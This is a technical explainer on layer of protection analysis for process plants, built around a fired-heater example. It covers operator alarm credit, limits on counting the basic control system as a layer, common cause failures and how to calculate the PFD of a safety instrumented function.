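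CCPS's access security covers both deliberate tampering and accidental changes. Some drain valves have a spring that closes them when the worker lets go of the handle, so that nobody leaves one open and walks away. A worker can defeat this protection by tying the handle open. The heater's alarm would have the same weakness if an operator could raise its set point or switch it off because it keeps sounding.

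Management of change means reviewing and approving a modification before making it. Dowell gives the example of a vessel with fire-resistant insulation. Design standards allow a smaller relief valve on such a vessel because the insulation keeps the contents from boiling during a fire. If the insulation is later damaged, or someone stores more fuel nearby, the relief valve may be too small even though nobody has changed the valve. The heater's alarm response could fail in the same way if the plant raised the firing rate, which would heat the tubes faster, or cut the number of night-shift operators.

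### Typical values and their origins

These are common values for layers that pass the tests:

| Layer | Typical PFD | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring-loaded relief valve | 0.01 | Clean service, large enough for the scenario, regular testing |
| Dike (wall around a tank) | 0.01 | Liquid below its boiling point, and the inflow stops before the dike is full |
| Operator response to an alarm | 0.1 | Enough time, a written response, training |
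| Instrumented trip, SIL 1 | 0.1 | Design and testing to the SIL |
| Instrumented trip, SIL 2 | 0.01 | Design and testing to the SIL |
| Instrumented trip, SIL 3 | 0.001 | Design and testing to the SIL |

The figure for the dike is from Bridges and colleagues, and the others are from the training slides. These figures are not very precise. A table from the 2001 textbook, which AIChE has published with corrections, gives a range for relief valves in the literature from 0.1 down to 0.00001, a factor of 10,000. The textbook's committee chose 0.01 from this range for screening, and analysts now copy that number into their worksheets. Bridges and colleagues, however, recall the textbook's value as 0.001 and credit later industry data with changing it to 0.01.

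Part of the range reflects real differences between plants. A relief valve on clean gas is much more reliable than one on acid, which can corrode it. According to the abstract of *Reliability Under Pressure* (2018), credit for a relief system depends on its design, installation and maintenance. If a site's records show damage every time a mechanic takes down a particular valve, the handbook's 0.01 does not apply to that valve.

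The PFD also depends on how often the site tests the device. For a device whose faults stay hidden until a test, the PFD is about half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. A valve that fails 0.02 times a year has a PFD of 0.01 if the site tests it every year and 0.05 if the site tests it every five years. The LOPA worksheet doesn't change when a maintenance department postpones a test, so the analysis can go out of date without anyone noticing.

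Following an engineering code isn't enough either. Bridges and colleagues point out that, apart from the standards for shutdown systems, committees wrote most of these codes without a particular PFD in mind. A site therefore has to compare its own test results with the PFD it has claimed. It should also count near misses, including every time a layer is found broken. Bridges and colleagues think a site should get 20 to 100 near-miss reports for each actual loss, and estimate that the industry gets about two. If they are roughly right, most sites don't learn of most of their layers' failures.

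### Everything that can defeat the layer

Dowell finds that analysts most often misunderstand the rule about a layer's boundary. The PFD has to cover everything that could stop the layer from working, including pipes, valves and people that the analyst may not think of as part of it.

Many relief valves have a block valve on the pipe before or after them, so that a mechanic can remove the relief valve for testing. If somebody forgets to reopen the block valve, the relief valve cannot protect the vessel, however good its condition. For rare failures, the PFD of the whole layer is approximately a sum:

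**PFD of the layer = PFD of the relief valve + probability that a block valve is closed + PFDs of other devices in the path**

During work on the 2015 CCPS book, several companies shared studies of these failures. Bridges and colleagues report that the relief valves had PFDs of 0.001 to 0.02. The companies found block valves wrongly closed with a probability of 0.01 to 0.04, although they were tagged as sealed open. Adding the two gives a total of 0.011 to 0.06, so in many cases the block valve contributed more to the total than the relief valve.

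The book's committee assigned a PFD of 0.1 to a relief valve with ordinary tagged block valves. To claim a lower PFD, the site must either show through independent audits that its workers leave a block valve closed less than 0.5 percent of the time or install something more reliable than a tag. It could install a pair of relief valves with a three-way valve that always leaves a full path to one of them, or it could use interlocking keys or position switches on the block valves to prevent startup until the path is open.

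Bridges and colleagues give only the ranges from these studies, without the number of valves or the methods, so it is hard to say how typical the figures are. But the committee's rule can be applied without precise figures, because even the lowest sum is slightly above 0.01 and the next power of ten is 0.1. The draft annex in Frederickson is consistent with this. It uses 0.01 for a relief valve in an example where no human error could isolate the valve during operation.

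Engineers often size a dike to hold 110 percent of the volume of its largest tank, which is enough if the tank leaks. But if a pipeline keeps filling the tank, the dike eventually overflows. The layer then has to include a way to notice the spill and stop the flow. Dowell asks whether an operator on rounds would notice it at night in a snowstorm. The analyst has to include the chance that either step fails in the layer's probability of failure.

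For an alarm response, the boundary includes the sensor, the alarm, its power supply, the operator and any equipment the operator uses to respond. The power supply matters because the alarm can't sound without it, whereas engineers design most shutdown functions to trip when power fails. If the operator has to close a valve by hand, somebody has to check that the valve still turns, that its handle is there and, in one of Dowell's examples, that no tree branch has grown through the wheel. For a shutdown function, somebody likewise has to check for bypasses and closed valves.

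### How much credit an operator can earn

An operator can recognize a false alarm and keep the plant running, which a simple trip cannot do. Many companies are still reluctant to count people as layers because people make mistakes.

Most guidance limits the credit for an operator's response to a factor of ten. HSE typically assumes a PFD of 0.1 for the operator in a well-designed system, and thinks that exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training might achieve 0.01 but no better. Equipment failures add to these probabilities. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm with a risk reduction factor above 10 as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, with the operator as part of that system. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) limits the credit for an operator's response to a PFD of 0.1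 in any LOPA.

A response that needs several people may earn no credit. Dowell describes a plant whose operators are away at weekends, so a tank's high-level alarm sounds in the boiler house. The boiler operator radios somebody else, who goes to close the valves. If each person has a PFD of 0.1, the two together have a PFD of about 0.2, even without counting radio failures, so the arrangement gets no credit.

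### Detection, diagnosis and action

An operator has to notice the alarm, work out what to do and do it before the accident becomes unavoidable. Bridges and his co-authors call the time available before the accident the process safety time. They usually want the operator to finish within half of it, a limit they call the maximum allowable response time. That limit should be more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. The training slides require about 20 minutes before a hazardous condition results, half of which is the 10-minute minimum for work out in the plant.

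Suppose a heater tube would burst 30 minutes after the alarm's set point, which leaves 15 minutes for the response:

| Step | From the control room | At the burners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the alarm | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Decide what to do | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cut the fuel | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |

The response from the control room qualifies, but the one at the burners takes a minute too long. Even if it were faster, it would fail unless the operator could also be out of harm's way when the time runs out, as the rule requires.

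An alarm is harder to notice when many others are going off. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites EEMUA's benchmarks of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Investigators from the oil company Esso once counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. An operator could miss the heater's alarm among that many, particularly since a loss of flow probably sets off others. The alarm therefore needs a high priority and a message that makes the danger clear.

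The 5 minutes for deciding applies to a clear alarm on a simple process, with written guidance at hand. Bridges and his co-authors allow 10 minutes for a complex unit, and they give no credit if the operator has to diagnose an unanticipated fault. They cite a 1983 handbook on human reliability in nuclear plants, which puts the chance of a correct diagnosis at 90 percent when operators have at least 10 minutes and 99 percent when they have 40. At 10 minutes, wrong diagnoses alone would account for the entire PFD of 0.1, before counting missed alarms or stuck valves. The operator's response at the heater should be more reliable than that, provided that the instruction is simply to cut the fuel first and look for the cause afterward.

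### Validating the 0.1

Bridges and his co-authors allow a site to claim a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 based on expert judgment if the operator has at least 15 minutes, the response has explicit instructions, no emergency response requires several people, and the operator can see whether the action is working. This is surprisingly lenient, since they also say a procedure and a training program are not enough to justify that value.

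Their calculation method is much stricter. It starts from an error probability of 0.0008 and multiplies it by a factor for practice, roughly (250/*n*)^0.6, where *n* is the number of times a year that an operator drills or actually performs the response. At once a year, the factor is about 27 and the error probability is 0.022. Time pressure doubles this, and the slight fatigue that they consider normal in the industry doubles it again, to about 0.09, which is just low enough for the response to qualify.

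But the method also has a factor for the quality of written procedures. Bridges and his co-authors regard it as normal for the industry that instructions are at most 75 percent accurate or missing where workers need them, and such instructions have a factor of 20. That alone raises 0.022 to 0.44. By their figures, a typical plant could not credit its operators at all until it had rewritten its procedures. The factors come partly from a published method for nuclear plants and partly from the consultancy's internal data, so outsiders cannot fully check them.

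They prefer to test people. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, argues that operators often have no time to look up a procedure when an alarm sounds, so they need to practice until the response is second nature. He suggests that this may take one drill per operator, per alarm, per year. Everyone who might be on duty has to take part, including those who cover for vacations and illness.

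Three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States, ran drills to test how operators respond to alarms. A supervisor or shift engineer gave a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. In the sample of results that Bridges and colleagues publish, operators went through 98 drills on 12 alarms without a failure. Average response times were between 2.2 and 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. Each drill took less than 15 minutes of staff time, and operators who had resisted the drills came to like them.

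The absence of failures is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about any single alarm because each had only 5 to 12 drills. Operators who fail one time in ten would still pass five drills in a row 59 percent of the time. It takes 29 drills without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1, and a site with eight operators who each drill once a year would need almost four years to complete them. Combining all 98 drills gives an upper limit of about 3 percent on the failure rate, but this is valid only if the alarms and operators are similar enough to pool. The companies believe they are, and propose testing only a sample of the combinations of operator and task.

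Bridges and his co-authors recommend doubling the error rate seen in drills, because a real alarm is more stressful. The observed rate here was zero, so doubling has an effect only if the site applies it to an upper limit on that rate. Doubling a limit of 3 percent gives 6 percent, which still supports a PFD of 0.1. However, the drills began when the operator received the card, so they did not measure whether anyone would have noticed the alarm.

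Dowell and Massello (2026) write that most sites don't run drills to validate the PFD. The PFD of 0.1 used for the heater is therefore an assumption until the plant has drilled its own operators.

### One work group, one credit

Suppose the heater also has a low-flow alarm, and the same operator answers both. Whatever makes the operator miss the first alarm, such as fatigue or a flood of other alarms, is probably still there when the second one sounds. If each alarm has a PFD of 0.1 on its own, but an operator who misses the first has a 0.5 chance of missing the second, the combined PFD is 0.05. That is five times the 0.01 you would get by multiplying the two PFDs.

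Bridges and colleagues let an analyst count a work group only once in a scenario. An operations shift is one group, so the two alarms together get a single credit of 0.1, even if different people on the same shift respond to them.

The rule also applies when a person causes the scenario. If an operator closes the heater's flow valve by mistake, the analysis has already counted that shift once, so the shift's response to the alarm gets no credit. The British guidance is slightly less strict, saying that an operator's failure to stop filling a tank "may preclude" credit for the same operator's response to a later alarm. Under the stricter rule, if such mistakes happen 0.1 times a year, the fuel shutdown needs a PFD of 10⁻⁴ against this cause, a tenth of what it needs when the control loop fails.

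## Counting the ordinary control system as a layer

The ordinary control system (BPCS), like a shift of operators who answer two alarms, can be a shared point of failure. At the heater, it can cause the loss of flow, and both the alarm and the minimum-fire action depend on it. An analyst who treats all three as independent misses that one fault in the control computer could cause the loss of flow and disable both protections.

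Clauses 9.3 and 9.4 of IEC 61511 set out how far an analyst may count the ordinary control system, or basic process control system (BPCS), as a protection layer. *BPCS Requirements*, a document on Scribd, reproduces both clauses from the 2016 edition and guidance from the standard's second part. A 2020 IEC technical report lists the limits on BPCS layers among the changes from the first edition, so a LOPA done before 2016 may not follow them.

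### A factor of ten at most

Clause 9.3 lets an analyst claim the BPCS as a protection layer with a risk reduction factor of at most 10 (a PFD of 0.1). A company that wants more credit has to design and manage the BPCS to the full standard. SIL 1 begins just above a factor of 10, so claiming a factor of 20 for the minimum-fire action would mean claiming a SIL 1 function without having built one. The floor on control-loop failure rates, about once in 11 years, has the same rationale.

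The factor of 10 predates the clause. In a Kenexis podcast, Marszal says most LOPA procedures have used it since the early 1990s. A table in AIChE's 2001 textbook gives a literature range of 0.1 to 0.01 for the PFD of a BPCS, and the textbook's committee chose 0.1.

A plant still has to show that its layer achieves the factor of 10. Under the standard's guidance, it should do this with a reliability analysis or operating history, and should specify in writing how it designs, tests and operates the layer. The minimum-fire action shows why testing matters even for equipment in daily use. Its fuel valve moves all day, so operators would soon notice if it stuck. But the logic that turns the valve down on low flow may not run for years, and a wrong set point can stay hidden until then. If hidden faults arise 0.05 times a year and the plant tests only every five years, the PFD is about 0.12, which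 is too high for any credit.

### Two uses of the control system per scenario

Under a strict reading of independence, only one thing in a scenario could run through the BPCS. Marszal says the committee found that too restrictive and settled on two. Clause 9.3.4 puts the limit this way, for a BPCS that does not conform to the standard:

- If a BPCS failure starts the scenario, the analyst may count at most one BPCS layer.
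- If something else starts it, the analyst may count at most two.

The guidance counts a faulty sensor, a stuck valve, an operator's error and a computer fault as BPCS failures. An operator's response to an alarm is a BPCS layer if the BPCS carries the alarm. An AI controller that runs inside the BPCS is subject to the same limit.

If the heater's flow transmitter drifts and reads too high, the controller closes the flow valve and the true flow falls. The minimum-fire action uses the same transmitter, so it does not detect the low flow and leaves the burners at full fire. The tube-temperature alarm has its own sensors and can still work, so the base case counted only the alarm.

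An analyst who counted both would calculate 0.001 fires a year without a shutdown (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) instead of 0.01. The company would then buy a fuel shutdown with a PFD of 10⁻², and the heater would catch fire 10⁻⁴ times a year, ten times the target.

If the flow valve had jammed shut instead, the transmitter would read correctly and the minimum-fire action might well work. The limit would still allow only one BPCS layer, so the analyst could count either the alarm or the minimum-fire action, but not both.

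### When the pump fails instead

The limit is looser if the pump stops, because a pump is not normally part of the BPCS. Marszal assumes a pump that somebody turns on with a switch out in the plant. If the BPCS controlled the pump's speed, a BPCS fault could stop the pump, and the analyst would be back to one layer. With a plain switch, both layers may count:

| | Flow loop fails | Pump fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
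| Frequency of the cause | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Operator's response to the alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum-fire action | No credit | 0.1 |
| Fires without a fuel shutdown | 0.01 a year | 0.001 a year |
| PFD that the fuel shutdown needs | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |

In the pump column, the minimum-fire action works by turning down the main fuel control valve. If the operator responds to the alarm by turning down that same valve, both layers fail if it sticks. The Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs*, an engineering site's summary of CCPS's advice, allows credit for only one of two loops that share a valve. The 10⁻² therefore requires a third way to cut the fuel, besides the control valve and the shutdown valve, such as a separate valve that the operator can close from the control room.

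Even then, the extra credit helps less than it seems to, because one fuel shutdown has to protect against both causes. If the company applies its target to each scenario separately, the flow-loop scenario still requires a PFD of 10⁻³, and the credit for minimum fire changes nothing. If the company adds the causes together, the total without a shutdown is 0.011 fires a year, and the shutdown needs a PFD of about 9×10⁻⁴, compared with 5×10⁻⁴ without the credit. Both are in the SIL 3 range. Saving operators a restart is probably still the better reason to install the minimum-fire action.

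### Why the limit is two

Marszal defends the limit with a fault tree, an argument he says he presented at an ISA conference in 2003. Two layers that share only the BPCS's processor can still reach a combined risk reduction factor of 100, but three cannot reach 1,000 because the shared processor limits their combined risk reduction.

Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose each layer's own parts have a PFD of 0.1, and the processor has a PFD of 0.002. All the layers fail together if each one fails for its own reasons, or if the processor fails. For *n* layers:

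**Combined PFD ≈ 0.1ⁿ + 0.002**

| BPCS layers | PFD from multiplying | PFD with the shared processor | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.102 | Negligible |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 times |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 21 times |

With two layers, simple multiplication is close enough for a method that is accurate to about a factor of ten. With three, the actual risk reduction factor is about 330, not the 1,000 that multiplication gives. A fourth layer adds very little, and the factor can't exceed 500 however many layers are added.

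The same arithmetic explains why a BPCS failure that starts the scenario counts as one of the two places. Suppose the flow loop fails 0.1 times a year and the processor causes 2 percent of those failures, or 0.002 a year. The alarm can't stop these because it needs the same processor. It stops nine-tenths of the rest, which leaves 0.0098 a year. The total is about 0.012 a year, compared with the 0.01 an analyst gets by multiplying the loop's failure rate by the alarm's one-in-ten chance of failing.

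The limit of two layers is therefore a reasonable default, but the arithmetic doesn't require it. For two layers to have a combined PFD within a factor of two of the claimed 0.01, the components they share must have a PFD of 0.01 or lower. For three layers, the shared components must have a PFD of 0.001 or lower. A processor with a PFD of 0.0001 could support a third layer, though the standard would not allow one. A processor with a PFD of 0.03 could not support even a second layer.

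For this last case, Clause 9.3.5 requires each BPCS layer to be separate enough from the cause, and from the other BPCS layer, that its claimed risk reduction holds. The guidance calls for a quantitative analysis to support this, which it says "is not trivial" because it has to include software, communications and power supplies as well as the processor.

### A standby controller is not a second controller

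Many control systems have two processors, which vendors often call redundant. In a hot-standby arrangement, one processor runs the plant, and the other takes over if the system's diagnostics detect a fault in the first.

But if the diagnostics miss the fault, no handover takes place. Marszal tells listeners that their control system "is not redundant", even if their vendor has promised that it is. In a safety controller, he explains, all the processors do the work all the time, and the system compares their results before it sends anything to a valve. He thinks this is unrealistic for ordinary control loops because they are too complicated to compare cycle by cycle.

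A note to clause 9.3.5 likewise states that a hot backup is not independent of the primary controller, because the two share a backplane (the circuit board that the cards plug into), firmware, diagnostics and the mechanism that transfers control. A firmware bug, for instance, is present in both.

An analyst who treated the standby as an independent processor would square the 0.002 in the calculation above, giving 0.000004. The shared term would nearly vanish, and three or four layers on one control system would look sound. Hot standby keeps the plant running through faults that the diagnostics detect, so it may justify a lower number for the processor, but the analyst has to base that number on the faults that the diagnostics miss.

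### What else the layers may share

The processor is only one item on the standard's list of things to check. These are some of the others, with ways in which each could defeat the heater's alarm response and minimum-fire action together:

| Shared part | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Input card | The card freezes, and both flow and tube temperature stay at their last normal readings |
| Output card | The card fails, and neither the operator nor the minimum-fire action can move a fuel valve |
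| Network | The network goes down while carrying both the alarm and the flow reading |
| Operator screen | An operator silences the alarm and leaves the fuel valve in manual control |
| Engineering tools | An engineer loads an old version of the program, with wrong set points for both layers |
| Bypass switch | A technician disables both layers for maintenance and forgets to restore them |

The cards can fail more often than the processor, according to The Petro Solutions. If the two layers shared an input card with a PFD of 0.01, their combined PFD would be 0.01 + 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.022. The risk reduction factor would drop from about 83 to about 45. Marszal's rule of thumb is that two BPCS layers need separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves, and may share only the processor.

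If they share more than that, the analyst needs a different method. Kenexis' *Fault Tree Analysis to Extend LOPA for Shared Components* describes a butane storage tank where one set of level transmitters serves the control loop, the alarm and the shutdown. Multiplying three PFDs would be much too optimistic, because a fault in the transmitters can defeat all three, whereas a fault tree counts that shared failure once. AIChE has published a case study of a similar tank.

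Clause 9.4 extends the question to all protection layers, including those with no equipment in common. The company has to assess whether a common cause failure (a single fault or circumstance that disables several layers) is unlikely enough, given the protection it needs. The assessment has to cover how independent the layers are, how far apart they are, and how differently they work.

Two flow meters on the same pipe, for example, may have separate connections, but Marszal points out that the same fluid can plug both at once. According to a note in the standard, whatever plugs a shutdown sensor may also plug a relief valve. The heater's tube-temperature alarm is valuable because it doesn't measure flow. In the California accident, a second flow meter beside the first would also have missed the diversion.

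The company may make this assessment by judgment unless it needs a total risk reduction factor above 10,000 from instruments. Above that, under clause 9.2, it must first reconsider the design, for example by reducing the amount of hazardous material or adding protection that doesn't depend on instruments. If it still needs more than 10,000, it must calculate the effect of common causes. The heater needs exactly 10,000 for either cause alone (10 × 1,000 for the flow loop and 10 × 10 × 100 for the pump). A company that adds the two causes together needs 20,000, which is above the threshold.

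### Counting the control system only once

Some engineers apply a stricter rule than the standard's. The Petro Solutions describes two approaches, and in the more conservative one, the analyst assumes that if one BPCS loop fails, every other loop on the same processor fails too. The BPCS then counts only once in a scenario, either as the cause or as a single layer.

This makes the PFD required of the heater's fuel shutdown ten times stricter. If the flow loop fails, the alarm gets no credit, and the shutdown needs a PFD of 10⁻⁴. If the pump fails, only one of the two BPCS layers counts, and the shutdown needs 10⁻³. A company could avoid some of this increase by moving the alarm to separate hardware. In *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004) gave an alarm credit only if it was independent of the BPCS.

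Bridges and colleagues take a middle position. They accept two BPCS loops as layers only if the loops have separate sensors, input and output cards, processor cards, and valves. The loops may share only the backplane. The backplane is also a common part, as the note on hot standby shows, though it is presumably simpler and more reliable than a processor.

The argument for allowing two layers on one processor is that sensors and valves fail more often than processors, so assuming that every failure is in the processor exaggerates the risk. Exaggerating the risk also creates hazards, because it leads plants to add shutdown functions they don't need. Bridges and colleagues point out that these functions cause unnecessary shutdowns, followed by hazardous restarts.

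The stricter rule is easier to apply correctly. It doesn't require years of failure data or a specialist in fault trees, and analysts are less likely to overlook something that the loops share. It also allows for human error. Marszal's fault tree is convincing for hardware, but an engineer who loads the wrong program can defeat both layers without any component failing. Petro Solutions makes secure access to the BPCS a condition of counting a second layer, because program changes and bypassed alarms can otherwise cancel the benefit.

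In practice the standard is closer to the stricter rule than clause 9.3.4 suggests. Its guidance lets a company credit only one BPCS layer unless a quantitative analysis supports the second. Many plants probably haven't done that analysis and so shouldn't claim two.

### A standard for low-integrity layers

Whether a layer achieves a factor of 10 also depends on how the plant looks after it in operation. Suppose the minimum-fire action has a PFD of 0.05 when it is in service, but operators keep the fuel valve in manual control, where the action can't work, for five weeks a year. The action is then unavailable for about 10 percent of the year, which raises its true PFD to about 0.14. It would no longer qualify as a layer, although the LOPA worksheet would still show 0.1.

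IEC 61511 has detailed requirements on bypasses, testing and changes for shutdown systems, but there were far fewer requirements for instrumented layers below that level. ISA's *Identification and Mechanical Integrity of Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks* (2021) required companies to inspect and test such equipment and document the results. But Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* reports that no consensus standard covered the whole life of these layers, and that companies didn't always apply formal controls to changes and bypasses.

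ISA filled this gap in late 2025 with ANSI/ISA-84.91.03, *Functional Safety: Low Integrity Protection Layers*. A low-integrity protection layer is an instrumented safeguard outside the SIS with a claimed risk reduction factor of 10 or less. Companies have to identify, test and document these layers, and control bypasses and changes. For the minimum-fire action, somebody has to know that a LOPA relies on it before an operator leaves the valve in manual or an engineer changes the set point. Marszal says that checking the design doesn't necessarily involve the reliability calculation required for a SIL.

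Angela Summers, a co-chair of the committee that wrote the standard, told Processing Magazine that the committee deliberately avoided writing another IEC 61511. She has worked on cases where the function that failed was an interlock outside the SIS that somebody had bypassed or managed badly. Summers also argues in *Measuring the Reliability of Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks* that maintenance records have to prove the risk reduction that an analysis assumes, and that failures can become more frequent as equipment ages. A plant that validated its minimum-fire action ten years ago would therefore have to keep checking it.

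The new standard may also increase the number of LOPAs. Summers says many companies applied LOPA to a scenario only if they expected it to need an SIS, which left other credited safeguards outside any formal program. Bridges and Dowell think companies already do far too many LOPAs, so they probably won't welcome an increase.

According to ISA's description of its scope, the standard excludes alarm management, cybersecurity and the design of operator screens, which have their own standards, so several documents cover the heater's alarm response. The standard also leaves the classification of layers, and the credit for each, to IEC 61511, so a company could test and document three BPCS layers faultlessly and still be wrong to count all three.

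Compliance with the standard is voluntary, and regulators don't usually inspect plants for it. Kevin Klein, a Chevron engineer who co-chaired the committee, expects the standard to matter mainly after accidents, when investigators ask what standards existed and whether the company did something equivalent.

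## Crediting a safety instrumented function

The heater's fuel shutdown needs a PFD of 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 demands. Engineers calculate the PFD from how often each part fails and how long the failure stays hidden, which they call SIL verification. They can't confirm the figure by waiting for demands, because in the base case the shutdown should be needed only about once in 100 years.

### Hidden faults and proof tests

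Many failures of a SIF are safe or brief. If the fuel valve closes by itself, the heater shuts down unnecessarily, which is expensive but puts the fire out. If a transmitter goes dead, the system's diagnostics will usually detect it, and a technician can often repair it within hours. A fuel valve stuck open is more dangerous because the fault stays hidden until somebody tests the valve or it has to close in an emergency. Periodic checks called proof tests are meant to find such faults.

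Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics don't detect, and T the time between proof tests. Right after a successful test, the chance that the valve has failed is zero. At a time *t* later it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when failures are rare, so it climbs in a nearly straight line to λT just before the next test. A demand can come at any point in between, so the analyst takes the average:

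**PFD ≈ (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λT/2**

For a valve with λ = 0.02 a year and yearly tests, this gives the PFD of 0.01 mentioned earlier. The PFD is also the fraction of time the valve is broken. It fails about once in 50 years, and the fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the valve is broken 1 percent of the time.

Most proof tests find no failures. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives the example of a device that would pass about 56 yearly tests before one found a failure. A plant with 25 such devices should find a failure about every two years. A long run of clean tests on one device is therefore normal and isn't a reason to stop testing it.

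The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault and leaves the valve as good as new. Suppose the yearly test confirms that the valve moves but not that it shuts tightly, and so misses a tenth of the dangerous faults. If those faults stay hidden until the plant replaces the valve after ten years, the PFD is 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.019, nearly double the 0.01 for a test that finds every fault.

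### Two valves in series

The heater needs a PFD ten times lower than the 0.01 that one valve provides. The plant could test the valve ten times as often, about every five weeks, but testing a fuel valve usually means interrupting the fuel or bypassing the valve. Plants more commonly install a second valve in the same fuel line, so that either one can cut off the fuel.

If the valves fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time *t* is (λ*t*)², and its average over the interval is (λT)²/3. Squaring the PFD of one valve would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because the plant tests both valves on the same day. Each valve's chance of having failed is therefore highest at the same time, late in the interval.

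Independence is the doubtful part. Dirt in the fuel gas can make both valves stick, and a technician who uses the wrong grease on one will probably use it on the other. Engineers allow for this with a number called β, the share of a device's failures that have a common cause and disable both devices. Those failures happen at a rate of βλ, and the second valve is no help against them, so they contribute as much as a single device with that failure rate would:

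**PFD of two devices ≈ (λT)²/3 + βλT/2**

Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives the same formula in terms of the PFD of one device. Strictly, the first term should use only the independent failures, but with a small β this changes little. For the heater's valves, with β = 0.1:

| | Test every year | Test every six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One valve | 0.01 | 0.005 |
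| Both valves fail independently | 0.00013 | 0.00003 |
| Both valves fail from a common cause | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Two valves, total | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |

With yearly tests, the pair of valves has a PFD slightly above the 0.001 that the heater needs, and nearly 90 percent of that PFD is due to common cause failures. A third valve would remove almost all of the part due to independent failures but leave the PFD at about 0.001, because in this model a common cause disables all three valves. Testing every six months halves the common cause part and lowers the pair's PFD to about 0.0005.

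A plant can get most of that benefit without more tests by staggering them. Teaching notes from NTNU, the Norwegian technical university, distinguish testing devices together from testing them half an interval apart. If technicians test one valve in January and the other in July, and check both whenever one has failed, a fault that affects both stays hidden for at most six months, and the PFD is about 0.0006.

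Sensors often come in threes, with a shutdown when any two agree. One faulty sensor then can't shut the heater down unnecessarily or prevent a needed shutdown. But the function fails if both sensors in any of the three pairs fail, so the independent term rises to (λT)², three times that of two devices. Lundteigen and Rausand leave the common cause term at βλT/2, while Groot doubles it because more combinations of sensors can fail together. With the valves' figures, the total is 0.0014 by the first method and 0.0024 by the second.

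### How large β is in practice

When common causes make up nearly all of the PFD, the result depends mostly on β, and for a long time the oil and gas industry had few data on it. Analysts relied on expert judgment and figures from nuclear plants. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, went through some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and discussed the failures with operating staff, to separate the independent ones from those with a shared cause. They proposed values two to four times those in the 2013 edition of a widely used Norwegian handbook:

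| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common cause events | β in the 2013 handbook | β proposed in 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |

With the old 5 percent, the heater's pair of valves has a PFD of about 0.0006 and passes with yearly tests. With 12 percent, the same pair has a PFD of about 0.0013 and fails.

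The new values are averages over very different sites. Some installations had no common cause failures for certain equipment, and others had a disproportionate number. Hauge and colleagues therefore supply checklists for adjusting β to a particular plant, covering design, environment, and operation and maintenance. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) has since updated the handbook's values. IEC 61511 builds on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. According to IEC (2026), the new edition of the second part of IEC 61508 introduces requirements on common causes. Voting on that edition closed in November.

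A plant can also lower β by making the two devices different. Two valves of different designs are less likely to share a cause of failure, and so are two sensors that measure different things.

### From one device to the whole function

So far the calculation has covered only valves. The fuel shutdown also needs its flow transmitters and its logic unit, and it fails if any of the three parts fails. When each PFD is small, the PFD of the SIF is approximately their sum. Suppose the heater has two flow transmitters, either of which can trigger the shutdown, each with λ = 0.005 a year and β = 0.1, and a logic unit with a PFD of 0.0001:

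| Part | All tested every year | Valves tested every six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two flow transmitters | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Logic unit | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Two fuel valves | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Whole SIF | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |

The valves contribute most of the total in both columns, so a more expensive logic unit would hardly reduce it. If the valves are tested every six months, the shutdown reaches 0.0009 and meets the requirement. A SIF that needs electricity or compressed air to act would need another term for the loss of that supply, but the heater's valves close when they lose power.

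Repairs can use up the remaining margin. If a transmitter fails a test and the plant takes the whole shutdown out of service to replace it while the heater keeps running, the heater has no protection from the shutdown during the work. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate an example with two devices, yearly tests and one-month repairs. If common causes are ignored, hidden faults contribute about 0.00003 to the PFD and repairs about 0.0015, over fifty times as much. If the plant stops the process during the repair, the repair contributes nothing.

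### Failures without a failure rate

These formulas cover random hardware failures, in which a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or software, and it happens whenever conditions expose the mistake. If an engineer enters a low-flow set point that is too low, the shutdown will act too late every time. Two logic units with the same program will both act too late, and a proof test against the same wrong specification will pass.

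The California heater's shutdown failed in this way. Its flow meter was upstream of the diversion, so a lower λ or more frequent tests would have made no difference.

IEC (2025), in draft guidance on IEC 61508, states that the probability of systematic failures generally can't be quantified and that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software has no faults. The standards therefore require development practices instead of a failure rate. Competent staff must follow safety management procedures and use specified design and checking techniques, which become more demanding as the SIL rises. An independent assessor must review the result. A company that meets all the requirements may treat the target PFD as achieved.

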